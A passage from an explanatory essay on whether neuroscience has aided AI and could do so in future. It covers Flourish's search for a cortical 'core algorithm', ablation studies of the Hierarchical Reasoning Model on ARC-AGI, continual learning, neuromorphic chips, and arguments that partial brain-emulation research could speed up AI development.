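
The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby go further and describe the mind as a collection of devices that evolution shaped for particular problems. Their best-known evidence comes from a card puzzle. People see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but most people get it wrong. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show drinks and ages, most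 people get it right, although the logic is identical. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats.

The puzzle doesn't settle where the ability comes from. Adults have spent years enforcing and evading rules about what people may do, so a general learning algorithm could also have made them good at this kind of problem. Newly hatched turtles are a much clearer case of inherited ability because they have had no chance to practise.

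In 2014, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested an intermediate possibility. The cortex might combine a limited set of elementary operations differently in different areas, as a computer processor runs many programs with the same set of instructions. Researchers would then have to discover both the operations and how each area arranges them.

A shared learning procedure in the cortex remains plausible, and the ferret experiments are hard to explain if each area can do only its own job. But most of the evidence is about whether areas of cortex are alike, not whether the procedure is simple. Every column could follow the same very complicated procedure, since each synapse alone contains many hundreds of kinds of protein.

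### Flourish and the search for a core algorithm

Flourish, a New York company, is trying to find out whether the brain runs on a few simple principles. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) describes the project as a search for what the founders call the brain's "core algorithm".

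Much of that month's press coverage of Flourish came from one WIRED article of 4 June. SiliconANGLE, Tech Times and Hoodline's *Bezos Bets Big on Secretive SoHo Lab Chasing 50-Watt AI Brain* (2026) all drew on it, so their agreement about the investment is not independent confirmation. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had reported the same valuation in April, citing unnamed people who knew about the talks. The descriptions of Flourish's technical aims come from the company and its backers.

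SiliconANGLE names two founders of Flourish, Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. Reardon led the creation of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, and co-founded CTRL-labs, whose wristband turns nerve signals into computer commands. Hoodline also lists the brothers R. Jacob and Joshua Vogelstein as founders, and Catalio Capital, an investor in Flourish, calls Joshua a co-founder on its website. Jacob is a managing partner at Catalio, so the firm's praise for Flourish is not independent.

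Flourish plans to map neurons with electron microscopes in its own laboratory and turn what it learns into AI software. One focus is cortical columns. The company had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March, according to Hoodline. SiliconANGLE reports that it hopes for a breakthrough within five years. It wants to release a model that keeps learning on consumer devices sooner than that, and is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run the model.

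Microscopes alone are unlikely to reveal the algorithm. Mouse cortex is about a millimetre thick, so a column half a millimetre wide would occupy a quarter of a cubic millimetre. The existing cubic-millimetre map of mouse visual cortex already covers the volume of about four columns. Better maps would help, but Flourish will also need experiments on living tissue to see how connections change, and a theory to test.

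Reardon describes the goal as "a synthetic artificial intelligence brain that runs on 50 watts or less". A human brain uses about 20 watts. The company says a data-centre graphics card draws about 30 times as much, or 600 watts, so its target would be a twelvefold reduction. But these figures don't account for how much useful work a brain or a card does with that power.

Tech Times attributes the brain's efficiency partly to neurons signaling only when they have something to pass on and to brains storing and processing information in the same place. Ordinary chips keep moving data between memory and processor. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* says Flourish aims to improve the design of AI models instead of building new chips. That could work if wasteful software causes most of the efficiency gap. If the savings come mainly from the physics of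 living tissue, Flourish might find the algorithm and still need far more than 50 watts to run it.

Tech Times reported that, as of June 2026, Flourish had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions. It added that there may be no single core algorithm to find. Before the funding round closed, The Next Web called the company a "thesis at a frontier-lab valuation" because it had no working model, benchmark result or product.

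### A larva's brain and a chess puzzle

The Vogelsteins had already published an attempt to use a connectome for AI. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as the fixed middle of an artificial network. They trained only the parts that fed information into the larva's wiring and read the results out.

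The network with this wiring recognised 98% of handwritten digits, compared with 97% for a network of the same size with random fixed connections in the middle. On a harder set of small colour photographs, it scored 58% and the comparison network scored 52%. These gains are modest, and ordinary trained networks score much higher on the photographs. The comparison network also passed signals through only once, whereas the larva's wiring let them circulate. A fairer control would have been the same network with the larva's connections shuffled, but the paper reports no such test.

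Other results in the paper suggest that the larva's exact wiring matters little. Yu and colleagues made larger versions of the network, with up to five times as many neurons and random connections that matched the overall statistics of the original. These versions did better on the photographs. When they fed images through only some of the sensory neurons, 26 neurons involved in breathing worked better than 29 involved in sight if there were few training examples. They suggest that this may reflect specialised circuits or the immaturity of a six-hour-old larva. But one would expect the visual neurons to do better if the network were using wiring that had evolved for vision.

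The paper claims that a version trained on only 10,000 chess games was "nearly 10x better than any size transformer" at predicting moves. A transformer is the type of network behind today's large language models. But this version also had a trained component that received a description of the board, including which moves were legal and which would capture a piece. Its 232,912 trained values outnumbered the larva's 65,000 fixed connections, so the trained part may account for most of the performance. Training on 100 times as many games raised the score only from 59% to 63%.

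Another version solved 91.7% of chess puzzles, more than a larger transformer, but only with the help of a conventional search that looked six moves ahead, so the result is little evidence about the value of the larva's wiring. The larva's connections also never changed, so even a clear success would have shown only that an inherited circuit is useful, not how brains learn.

### Earlier and rival ventures

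Hawkins co-founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George to pursue his ideas. George later co-founded Vicarious and has spent his career trying to engineer intelligence closely modelled on the brain, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dileep George*. Neither company produced a general-purpose AI system that displaced conventional neural networks. That is some evidence that the core algorithm is hard to find, though both companies had far less money and much poorer maps of the cortex than Flourish has.

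EMD Group's *Turning human intelligence into AI* announces a corporate research project with a similar aim, a collaboration with the Transylvanian Institute of Neuroscience in Romania to study the brain's supposed "master" algorithm. The researchers want a theory of how changes in brain activity lead someone to recognise, say, a cat.

The Biological Computing Co. is trying to avoid the problem by computing with living neurons in a dish. Fortune (2026) reports that the company, founded by two neurosurgeons, raised $25 million after an early experiment in which the neurons recognised patterns in data. If this works on a useful scale, the company could sell the neurons' abilities without knowing how they learn.

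## What brain research has given to AI so far

Flourish and its rivals are betting that brain research will supply AI's next advance. AI has borrowed from the brain before, though less directly than people often suggest. Engineers took some methods from mechanisms that biologists had found in the brain, while other methods were only loosely inspired by it. Some came from elsewhere, and biologists noticed their likeness to the brain years later.

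### Visual cortex and convolutional networks

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, fired when a bar of light appeared at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells also responded best to one angle, but kept firing if the bar moved slightly. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond best to the same angle in neighbouring places.

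Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into an artificial network, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer of units detected a feature anywhere in an image. The next layer pooled the outputs of neighbouring detectors, so the network could still register a feature that had shifted slightly. Further pairs of layers responded to larger combinations of features, up to whole characters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used gradient descent to train a related network to read handwritten postcodes. It misread about 5% of the test digits.

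Networks of this type are called convolutional. The unit at row $i$ and column $j$ computes

$$y_{ij} = \phi\Big(b + \sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $w$ is a small grid of connection strengths, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\phi$ is a simple function such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Every unit in the layer uses the same $w$. If 10,000 units each had a separate connection to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image, the network would have to learn 100 million strengths. With a shared 3 × 3 grid it learns nine, plus $b$.

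Convolutional networks took their local connections and pooling from the cat experiments, so brain research did contribute to their design. Weight sharing and gradient descent did not come from those experiments. Biologists know of no way for one synapse to copy its strength to others across the cortex, as weight sharing would require. Mineault compares the repeated wiring of a fly's eye to a specialised convolutional network, but a fly grows its repeated circuits instead of copying what one of them has learned.

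Convolutional networks became dominant in 2012, when one won a photograph-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The basic design was more than 20 years old by then. The winners had over a million labelled photographs, fast graphics chips and some better training methods.

Later evidence suggests that the structure borrowed from the cat's visual cortex reduces the amount of training data a network needs, but that a network with enough data can do without it. In 2020, researchers at Google tested the Vision Transformer, which has much less of that structure built in. It cuts an image into patches and lets any patch exchange information with any other. After training on 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of comparable size, but after training on 300 million it matched or beat them.

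### Memory replay and the hippocampus

As a rat explores a maze, neurons in its hippocampus called place cells each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells which had fired together in the maze tended to fire together again while the rat slept. A year later McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them so that the cortex can learn slowly from a mixture of old and new events without overwriting what it already knows.

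DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score, used a similar technique in 2015. It stored its last million or so experiences and trained on random batches of 32. Successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to whatever has just happened. Random batches avoid this. In *Breakout*, DQN scored about 317 with replay and 10 without it.

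DQN's developers called experience replay biologically inspired, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the method by 1992, two years before the Wilson and McNaughton study, to get more learning out of each experience. DQN also replayed isolated moments picked at random, whereas a rat's hippocampus often replays a whole path in order, sometimes backwards, and much faster than the rat ran it. Replay greatly improved DQN's *Breakout* scores, but that doesn't mean its developers needed research on the hippocampus to think of it.

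### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning is a way to learn from the difference between one prediction and the next. It came from AI and psychology. Arthur Samuel used a version in a draughts program in the 1950s, and in 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner described animal learning as the correction of prediction errors. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto combined these lines of work, and Sutton set out the general method in 1988:

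$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

$V(s)$ is the reward the learner expects from situation $s$ onwards, $r$ is the reward it has just received, and $s'$ is the situation it is now in. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $\delta$ is the prediction error.

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. At first $V(\text{light})$ is 0, so the juice causes an error of 1 and $V(\text{light})$ rises to 0.5. On the next trial the error at the juice is 0.5, and $V(\text{light})$ rises to 0.75. After ten trials it is about 0.999, and the juice is no longer a surprise. The error has moved to the light, which is still a surprise because nothing predicts it. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

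Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when the animals got unexpected juice. After training, the neurons fired at the signal that predicted the juice instead, and went quiet if the juice didn't come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that this pattern matched temporal-difference learning. By then, a backgammon program that learned by this method already played nearly as well as the best humans.

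Neuroscience gained more from this exchange than AI did. Neuroscience benefited again in 2020, when a DeepMind team found that individual dopamine neurons in mice vary in how optimistic their predictions are, as in a method AI researchers had published in 2017. Researchers still dispute whether dopamine matches the AI methods. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine in mice better fits a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to find what caused it.

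### The case for borrowing

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis and colleagues made the best-known case that AI researchers should study the brain. They traced both deep learning and reinforcement learning to ideas about how brains and animals learn. They also argued that if biologists find that a brain uses an algorithm engineers have already built, this is a reason to think the algorithm belongs in a general intelligence, and to keep working on it when early results disappoint.

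Dopamine is a good example of validation. Engineers can learn from validation that a method is worth keeping, but not what is missing, and most of the progress since 2017 hasn't depended on it. Google researchers introduced transformers that year to translate text. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, a word from psychology. The mechanism computes a weighted average, and the researchers valued it largely because it lets chips process a whole passage in parallel.

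Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, focused on what AI still lacked. They said that language and games are recent human specialities, whereas animals have been perceiving, moving and adapting for 500 million years. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal, such as a beaver, would have to behave like the real one.

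Progress in language doesn't answer Zador and colleagues, because chatbots can't do what a beaver does. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games with no stated rules, are more relevant. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7%. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, but The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. On a private set of puzzle games, however, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than that predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ordinary AI methods are closing part of the gap that Zador and colleagues described, at least for on-screen tasks.

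### What the Hierarchical Reasoning Model borrowed

A brain-inspired system may do well for reasons other than the brain principle it uses. It usually also differs from its rivals in things such as training data, amount of computation and how carefully its developers tuned it. To test whether the principle helped, researchers have to replace the brain-inspired part with an ordinary one of equal size, keep everything else the same, and run the system again. They rarely do this, but they did for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* as a brain-inspired alternative to large language models.

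Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, started from three claims about the brain. Higher areas of cortex handle more abstract information than lower ones, different areas work at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first interpretation. HRM therefore has a fast low-level module and a slow high-level one. If $x$ is the puzzle and $L$ and $H$ are the states of the two modules, one cycle is

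$$L \leftarrow f_L(L + H + x) \ \text{ (twice)}, \qquad H \leftarrow f_H(H + L)$$

The model runs two cycles and reads an answer from $H$. It can then feed both states back in and try again, up to 16 times. During training, it receives the correct answer after each attempt and adjusts its connections.

HRM, which has 27 million adjustable values, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. HRM scored 5.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same puzzles, scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

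Wang and colleagues also compared the trained model with a mouse's brain. They measured the number of independent ways in which each module's activity varied, using the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation in one direction. If four directions vary equally, the participation ratio is 4, but if one value is 7 and the other three are 1, it is only 100/52, or about 1.9. In the trained HRM, the high-level module's participation ratio was 89.95, about three times the low-level module's 30.22. In mouse cortex, the participation ratio of high areas is about 2.25 times that of low areas. The two modules had almost the same participation ratio in an untrained HRM, so the difference came from training.

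Wang and colleagues admit that this evidence is correlational. The high-level state may vary in many ways simply because it holds the model's current answer, which has to be different for every puzzle.

### What happened when others removed the parts

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that are not public. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms that the model performed impressively for its size, scoring 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and left the rest of the training unchanged. Even without tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, so even that gap may not be due to the hierarchy.

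The repeated attempts mattered far more. One round of refinement during training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight attempts instead of one doubled it. The transformer in the original paper probably did so badly because Wang and colleagues seem to have trained it to answer in one pass. HRM does about as badly without refinement.

Refinement could also be considered a brain principle. Wang and colleagues linked it to feedback in the cortex, and linked the training after each attempt to brain rhythms that control when learning happens. But ARC Prize points out that the loop resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier machine-learning design. If every part of a model has a biological justification, those justifications can't be used to identify which part works.

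HRM is also less general than its score suggests. Its input is a grid and a code identifying the puzzle, without the puzzle's worked examples. It learns a separate code during training for each puzzle and each rotated or recoloured version of it, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was not in its training set. The training set included the worked examples of the test puzzles, but not their answers. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those puzzles alone, without the other 560, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version.

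Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 27.3 million values in HRM's network and another 448.7 million in the table that holds these codes, so the well-known figure of 27 million leaves out 94% of what the model stores.

### A smaller model without the biology

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published a simpler version of HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). In *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), she complained that the biological arguments made it very hard to see why HRM was designed as it was. She reinterpreted the high-level state as the current answer and the low-level state as scratch paper. In TRM, one small network with two layers updates the scratch paper six times, then uses it to revise the answer.

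TRM has 7 million values in its network, about a quarter as many as HRM, plus a table of codes of the same size. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, where a version with 5 million values scored 87.4% and HRM scored 55.0%, Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one feature at a time:

| Version of TRM | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Full TRM | 87.4% |
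| Two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortcut for training | 56.5% |

The most informative of these is the shortcut. To calculate how each connection should change, HRM uses only the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues defended this partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store the full history of its activity. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM through the full cycle of seven updates, which is less like a brain, and gained 31 points. A restriction that applies to brains doesn't necessarily help a computer that has enough memory to avoid it.

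The separate networks also turned out to be unnecessary. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and shared networks with the same total number of values. Shared networks did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku, and neither was better overall. The paper's model, which has one shared network and tighter control over how far each update can move the state, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with 13.6 million values.

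One of HRM's three principles, working at several speeds, may have survived. TRM still has a fast state and a slow one, and it did worse with only one. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) uses a single state whose parts change at different speeds. Each of its 512 channels keeps a running average of the network's output. The fastest channel keeps only the latest output, and the slowest moves 1/49 of the way towards it at each step. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. This beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and improved on its published ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4. Glass and colleagues think the slow channels help by making it harder to memorise the training puzzles. Working at several speeds could be a good idea that the brain also uses, although artificial networks with several speeds are decades old.

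Ordinary transformers have since overtaken most of these models. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched HRM and TRM with a small transformer he trained from scratch in an hour and a half. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million values that its developers designed around the layout of the grids. The figures below are for the public puzzles, with two attempts at each:

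| Model | Values in the network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer tested by Wang and colleagues | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6 million | 59.5% | 11.7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |

Cognizant reported this result itself, and its model is larger and more specialised than HRM, so the comparison isn't equal. The result still shows that a small network can do well on these puzzles without a brain-like hierarchy. Large general-purpose models now solve nearly all of them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

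### Learning without forgetting

People who want AI to draw on brain research again usually point out that brains are better than AI systems at learning throughout life, learning from little data, and running on little power.

An artificial network that learns a new task often loses an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis and colleagues offered a DeepMind method, elastic weight consolidation, as an example of neuroscience helping. Some synapses in animals become harder to change after learning, and the method imitates this by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

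$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the strength of connection $i$ after training on the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that connection, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the network protects old knowledge. Connections that are important to the old task therefore change less.

Elastic weight consolidation works in some settings and fails in others. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias trained networks of the same design to recognise handwritten digits, two digits at a time, then tested whether they could tell all ten apart. Elastic weight consolidation scored 20%, no better than a network with no protection. A replay method, which kept a few old examples and trained on them again, scored about 95%. Protecting synapses and replay both have counterparts in the brain, but replay did far better in this test.

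More recent work has reduced forgetting in language models through engineering. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught models new facts and then tested them on general questions they could previously answer. Scores fell by 89% when training could change every connection, and by 11% when it changed only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts. The models learned the new facts about equally well either way. This is a large improvement on one kind of forgetting, but the models learned only a few rounds of new facts, far less than they would learn from years of experience.

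In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google took a more brain-like approach, building a network whose parts update at different rates. They compared these rates to the different speeds of brain waves. Their model averaged 57.2% on a set of language and reasoning tests, against 52.3% for a transformer with the same number of parameters (1.3 billion) and the same amount of training text. But Titans, an earlier design from the same group, averaged 56.8%, so the newest idea added less than half a point. These general tests are also weak evidence of how well a model learns over months.

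### Learning from little data

A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is around 100,000 times as much. This comparison overstates how efficiently the child learns, because the child also sees and touches things and inherits a brain that evolution has already shaped.

The gap has attracted investors. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, the venture capitalist Cahn explains that his firm, Sequoia, backed a laboratory that seeks "the data efficiency of biology" because, in his view, data now limits AI more than computing power does. He is arguing for his own investment and offers no results.

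Ordinary networks can be made to learn from less data without borrowing from biology. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how much a language model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They used larger models, penalised large connection strengths much more heavily, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that these changes together could match a standard training recipe while using about a fifth of the data. The small ARC-AGI models also learn from little data, though rotating and recolouring each puzzle gives them up to a thousand versions of it. Neither result comes near a factor of 100,000, so the gap remains large even if ordinary methods can shrink it.

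### Using little power

The case for saving energy is clearest for brain-like chips, but the measured savings are modest. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2, Intel's experimental neuromorphic chip. They reported up to three times the speed of transformers on a small graphics chip, using half the energy. The model avoided most of the multiplications that a transformer needs, so part of the saving may come from the model rather than the chip.

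SpikingBrain, a set of language models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sends signals as spikes. Its developers started with the connection weights of Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, and trained them further. The models process very long texts quickly, largely because they use a form of attention that requires less computation and doesn't need spikes. The developers ran them on conventional graphics chips and calculated the energy savings from the energy each operation uses, rather than measuring them on a spiking chip.

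Spiking networks save energy only if their neurons rarely fire. In 2024 Zhanglu Yan and colleagues compared them with ordinary networks that had the same design and used low-precision numbers. In one image-recognition network that ran for six time steps, spiking used less energy on most hardware only if more than 93% of the neurons stayed silent at each step. Many earlier comparisons made spiking look more efficient than it was because they used a less efficient ordinary network.

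### Did scale matter more than biology?

AI's progress may have come mostly from computing power and data. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. The evidence mostly supports him. Convolutional networks went two decades without enough data, Vision Transformers did well with less built-in structure, and the models that nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 were general-purpose and enormously expensive to train.

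Scale explains the pace of recent progress better than it explains where the basic ideas came from. Several of the ideas that people scaled up had roots in the study of brains and animals, including the artificial neuron, which came from 1940s neuroscience. Scale also can't explain how TRM beat a model four times larger.

The other reading is that brain research has given AI little so far because neuroscientists have studied the parts of the brain that were easy to study and have not yet reached the findings that would matter. Hubel and Wiesel could describe what cells respond to by recording them one at a time. Nobody has yet measured how the cortex learns, so engineers have never been able to try its learning rule.

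This is plausible, and no failure to date counts against it, since any failure could be due to incomplete neuroscience. That also makes it a weak prediction. In a fair test, researchers would put a learning rule measured in living tissue into a network and compare it with gradient descent, using the same number of connections, the same data, the same computing power and equal care in tuning. HRM was tested in roughly this way only after it had become famous, and its brain-inspired hierarchy contributed a few points at most.

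## Why fragments of the brain's methods could reach AI before a whole copy exists

Building a working copy of a person will require measuring how the cortex learns, because without the ability to learn, a copy could not do most of what a person does. AI developers could try using the findings as soon as they were known, while the emulation might still be decades away. The worry about brain emulation comes largely from this difference in timing.

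### Bostrom's argument for spillover

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used the phrase "technology coupling" for two technologies linked so closely that developing one tends to produce the other. The second may be a necessary step towards the first, or an obvious next use of the same knowledge. He thought emulation and brain-inspired AI might be coupled in this way, so that people who push for the first could get the second. His argument runs roughly as follows:

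1. Researchers cannot emulate a human brain in one step. On the way they will get better scans, better models of cells and some knowledge of how circuits work.
2. Some of this knowledge will show how brains produce intelligence, well before anyone knows enough to copy a whole brain.
3. An AI developer can use an incomplete set of principles, because she can fill the gaps with ordinary engineering. Someone copying a particular brain cannot leave out anything important.
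4. AI developers will hear about the findings and have strong reasons to use them.
5. Serious progress towards emulation will therefore probably produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation.

The second premise is the most doubtful. If researchers can copy a brain with little understanding of the whole system, as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap supposes, they might nearly finish without learning anything an engineer could use. But every emulation project is short of computing power, and saving it requires more understanding, so the premise is probably true in practice.

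An exchange between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives some support to the third premise. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes Yudkowsky suggesting that there is a sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves. Hanson answered "Exactly." If they are right, a nearly finished emulation would be almost useless as a worker. But a single accurate component could still be very useful to an AI developer, who can train everything around it. So for some years, the research might be more useful to AI companies than to anyone who wanted an emulation.

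Participants in a 2011 workshop also thought that brain-inspired AI would probably come before whole brain emulation. They thought so a year before convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition, so their view is weak evidence of how brain research compares with today's AI.

The forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* hypothesizes that something more productive would become available almost as soon as human emulations existed. Knowledge from the brain would then reach AI after a complete copy was finished, rather than before as in Bostrom's route, but both routes lead to AI that uses that knowledge.

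### Why partial success could be worse than failure

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses Bostrom's point to argue against the research itself. Its author believes that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity, and therefore considers anything that brings it closer harmful. The author claims no expertise in neuroscience and says these opinions were formed recently.

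Parts of the brain that are large, common, near the surface and quick to act are easier to study than those that are tiny, rare, deep or slow. An electrode can record a spike in a millisecond, but no instrument can follow the chemistry of a single synapse through a week of learning. Researchers will therefore be able to model some features of the brain long before others. The author thinks it very unlikely that a scanning project would produce no data for the first 95% of the work and then everything at once.

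Researchers will be tempted to fill the remaining gaps in a brain model by training it. If they knew how human neurons respond from moment to moment but not how the connections change, they could invent a learning rule and tune it until the model did useful things. The model might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away, as its behavior came to depend more and more on a rule no human brain uses. Training a model to be useful is much easier than training it to be human, so each gap filled this way adds ability without making the copy much more accurate. In the author's view, the project would have built a working method for turning brain data into AI and shown everyone else that it could be done.

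The fly research gives this idea some support. Some of the visual models that Lappalainen and colleagues trained detected motion well, but not in the way a fly does.

Shortcuts that would make emulation easier have the same drawback. If a model of one neuron, or of one small patch of cortex, could stand in for millions of others, it would save an emulation project an enormous amount of work, but it would also be what an AI developer wants.

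One reader of the essay replied that a sensible project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never run out of control. The author answered that the danger comes from what someone else could do with the model of the mouse's cortex, not from the mouse itself. They could enlarge the model many times over and train it as AI companies train their networks. They could do this without understanding the cortex, so they would skip the difficult step of extracting principles from a copy. No one knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would learn better than an ordinary network of the same size.

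The author concludes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, while solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad. These percentages are illustrations, since nobody has a way to count the problems. A simple formula shows what the claim depends on. If $p_c$ is the chance that a project finishes, $p_s$ the chance that it stalls after producing something useful to AI, $B$ the benefit of a finished emulation and $H$ the harm done by the fragments, the project's expected value is

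$$V = p_c B - (p_c + p_s)H$$

The harm occurs whether the project finishes or stalls, because even a successful project has to pass through the partial stage. With a 5% chance of finishing and a 45% chance of stalling, the benefit would have to be more than ten times the harm to justify the project. With a 25% chance of each, it would have to be more than twice the harm. Nobody has good estimates of the two probabilities, the benefit or the harm.

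The formula also treats all fragments as equally harmful, and Steven Byrnes disagrees. He agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would probably be harmful, but he asks what each piece of research would enable. If most of the danger comes from the cortex's learning rule, and that rule is among the last things anyone measures, the harm could stay close to zero for most of the project and rise steeply near the end. Decades of work on microscopes and maps would then be fairly harmless. The author partly accepts this, and lists the mapping of connections among the ways the essay could be wrong.

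### Secrecy and copying without understanding

According to the essay, a single well-funded emulation project that leaked nothing would not help AI developers, but it is doubtful that anyone could run one. The work would take many years, and staff would leave and take its methods with them. Even news that something had worked would encourage others to attempt it by showing that the effort was not hopeless.

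Scanning a human brain would take so many people that a project could hardly hide its existence, though it might hide some of its results. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, estimates that scanning one brain within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, with a peak workforce of 1,500 to 4,000 people to build them and process the tissue. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work specifically on brain emulation. Most of the workforce would be cutting, staining and imaging tissue and would not need to know the learning rule, so a small group could in principle keep it secret, at least until somebody left or another laboratory measured the same thing.

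The other way to keep fragments of the brain's methods from reaching AI first is to copy a brain without understanding it. Researchers would scan a brain and run the copy, but avoid working out how any of it functions. If the copy failed, they would disband and publish nothing. The author accepts that this is logically possible with, say, a machine that recorded the position of every atom. Real projects can't work this way, because they have to test models of single cells, build partial datasets and simplify wherever they can. The author admits to giving little argument for this, but points out that people who think emulation is easier than it looks usually defend their view by proposing a shortcut, and shortcuts require understanding how the brain works.

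Even a project that aimed only to copy a whole brain would develop tools that could also copy a small piece of cortex. AI developers could copy such a piece much earlier than a whole brain and train it themselves. This part of the argument is weaker, because the tools are dangerous only if somebody uses them to capture something that helps a machine learn. Laboratories have been publishing their tools for mapping insect brains for years, along with the maps, and AI has gained very little from either.

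### The poor record so far

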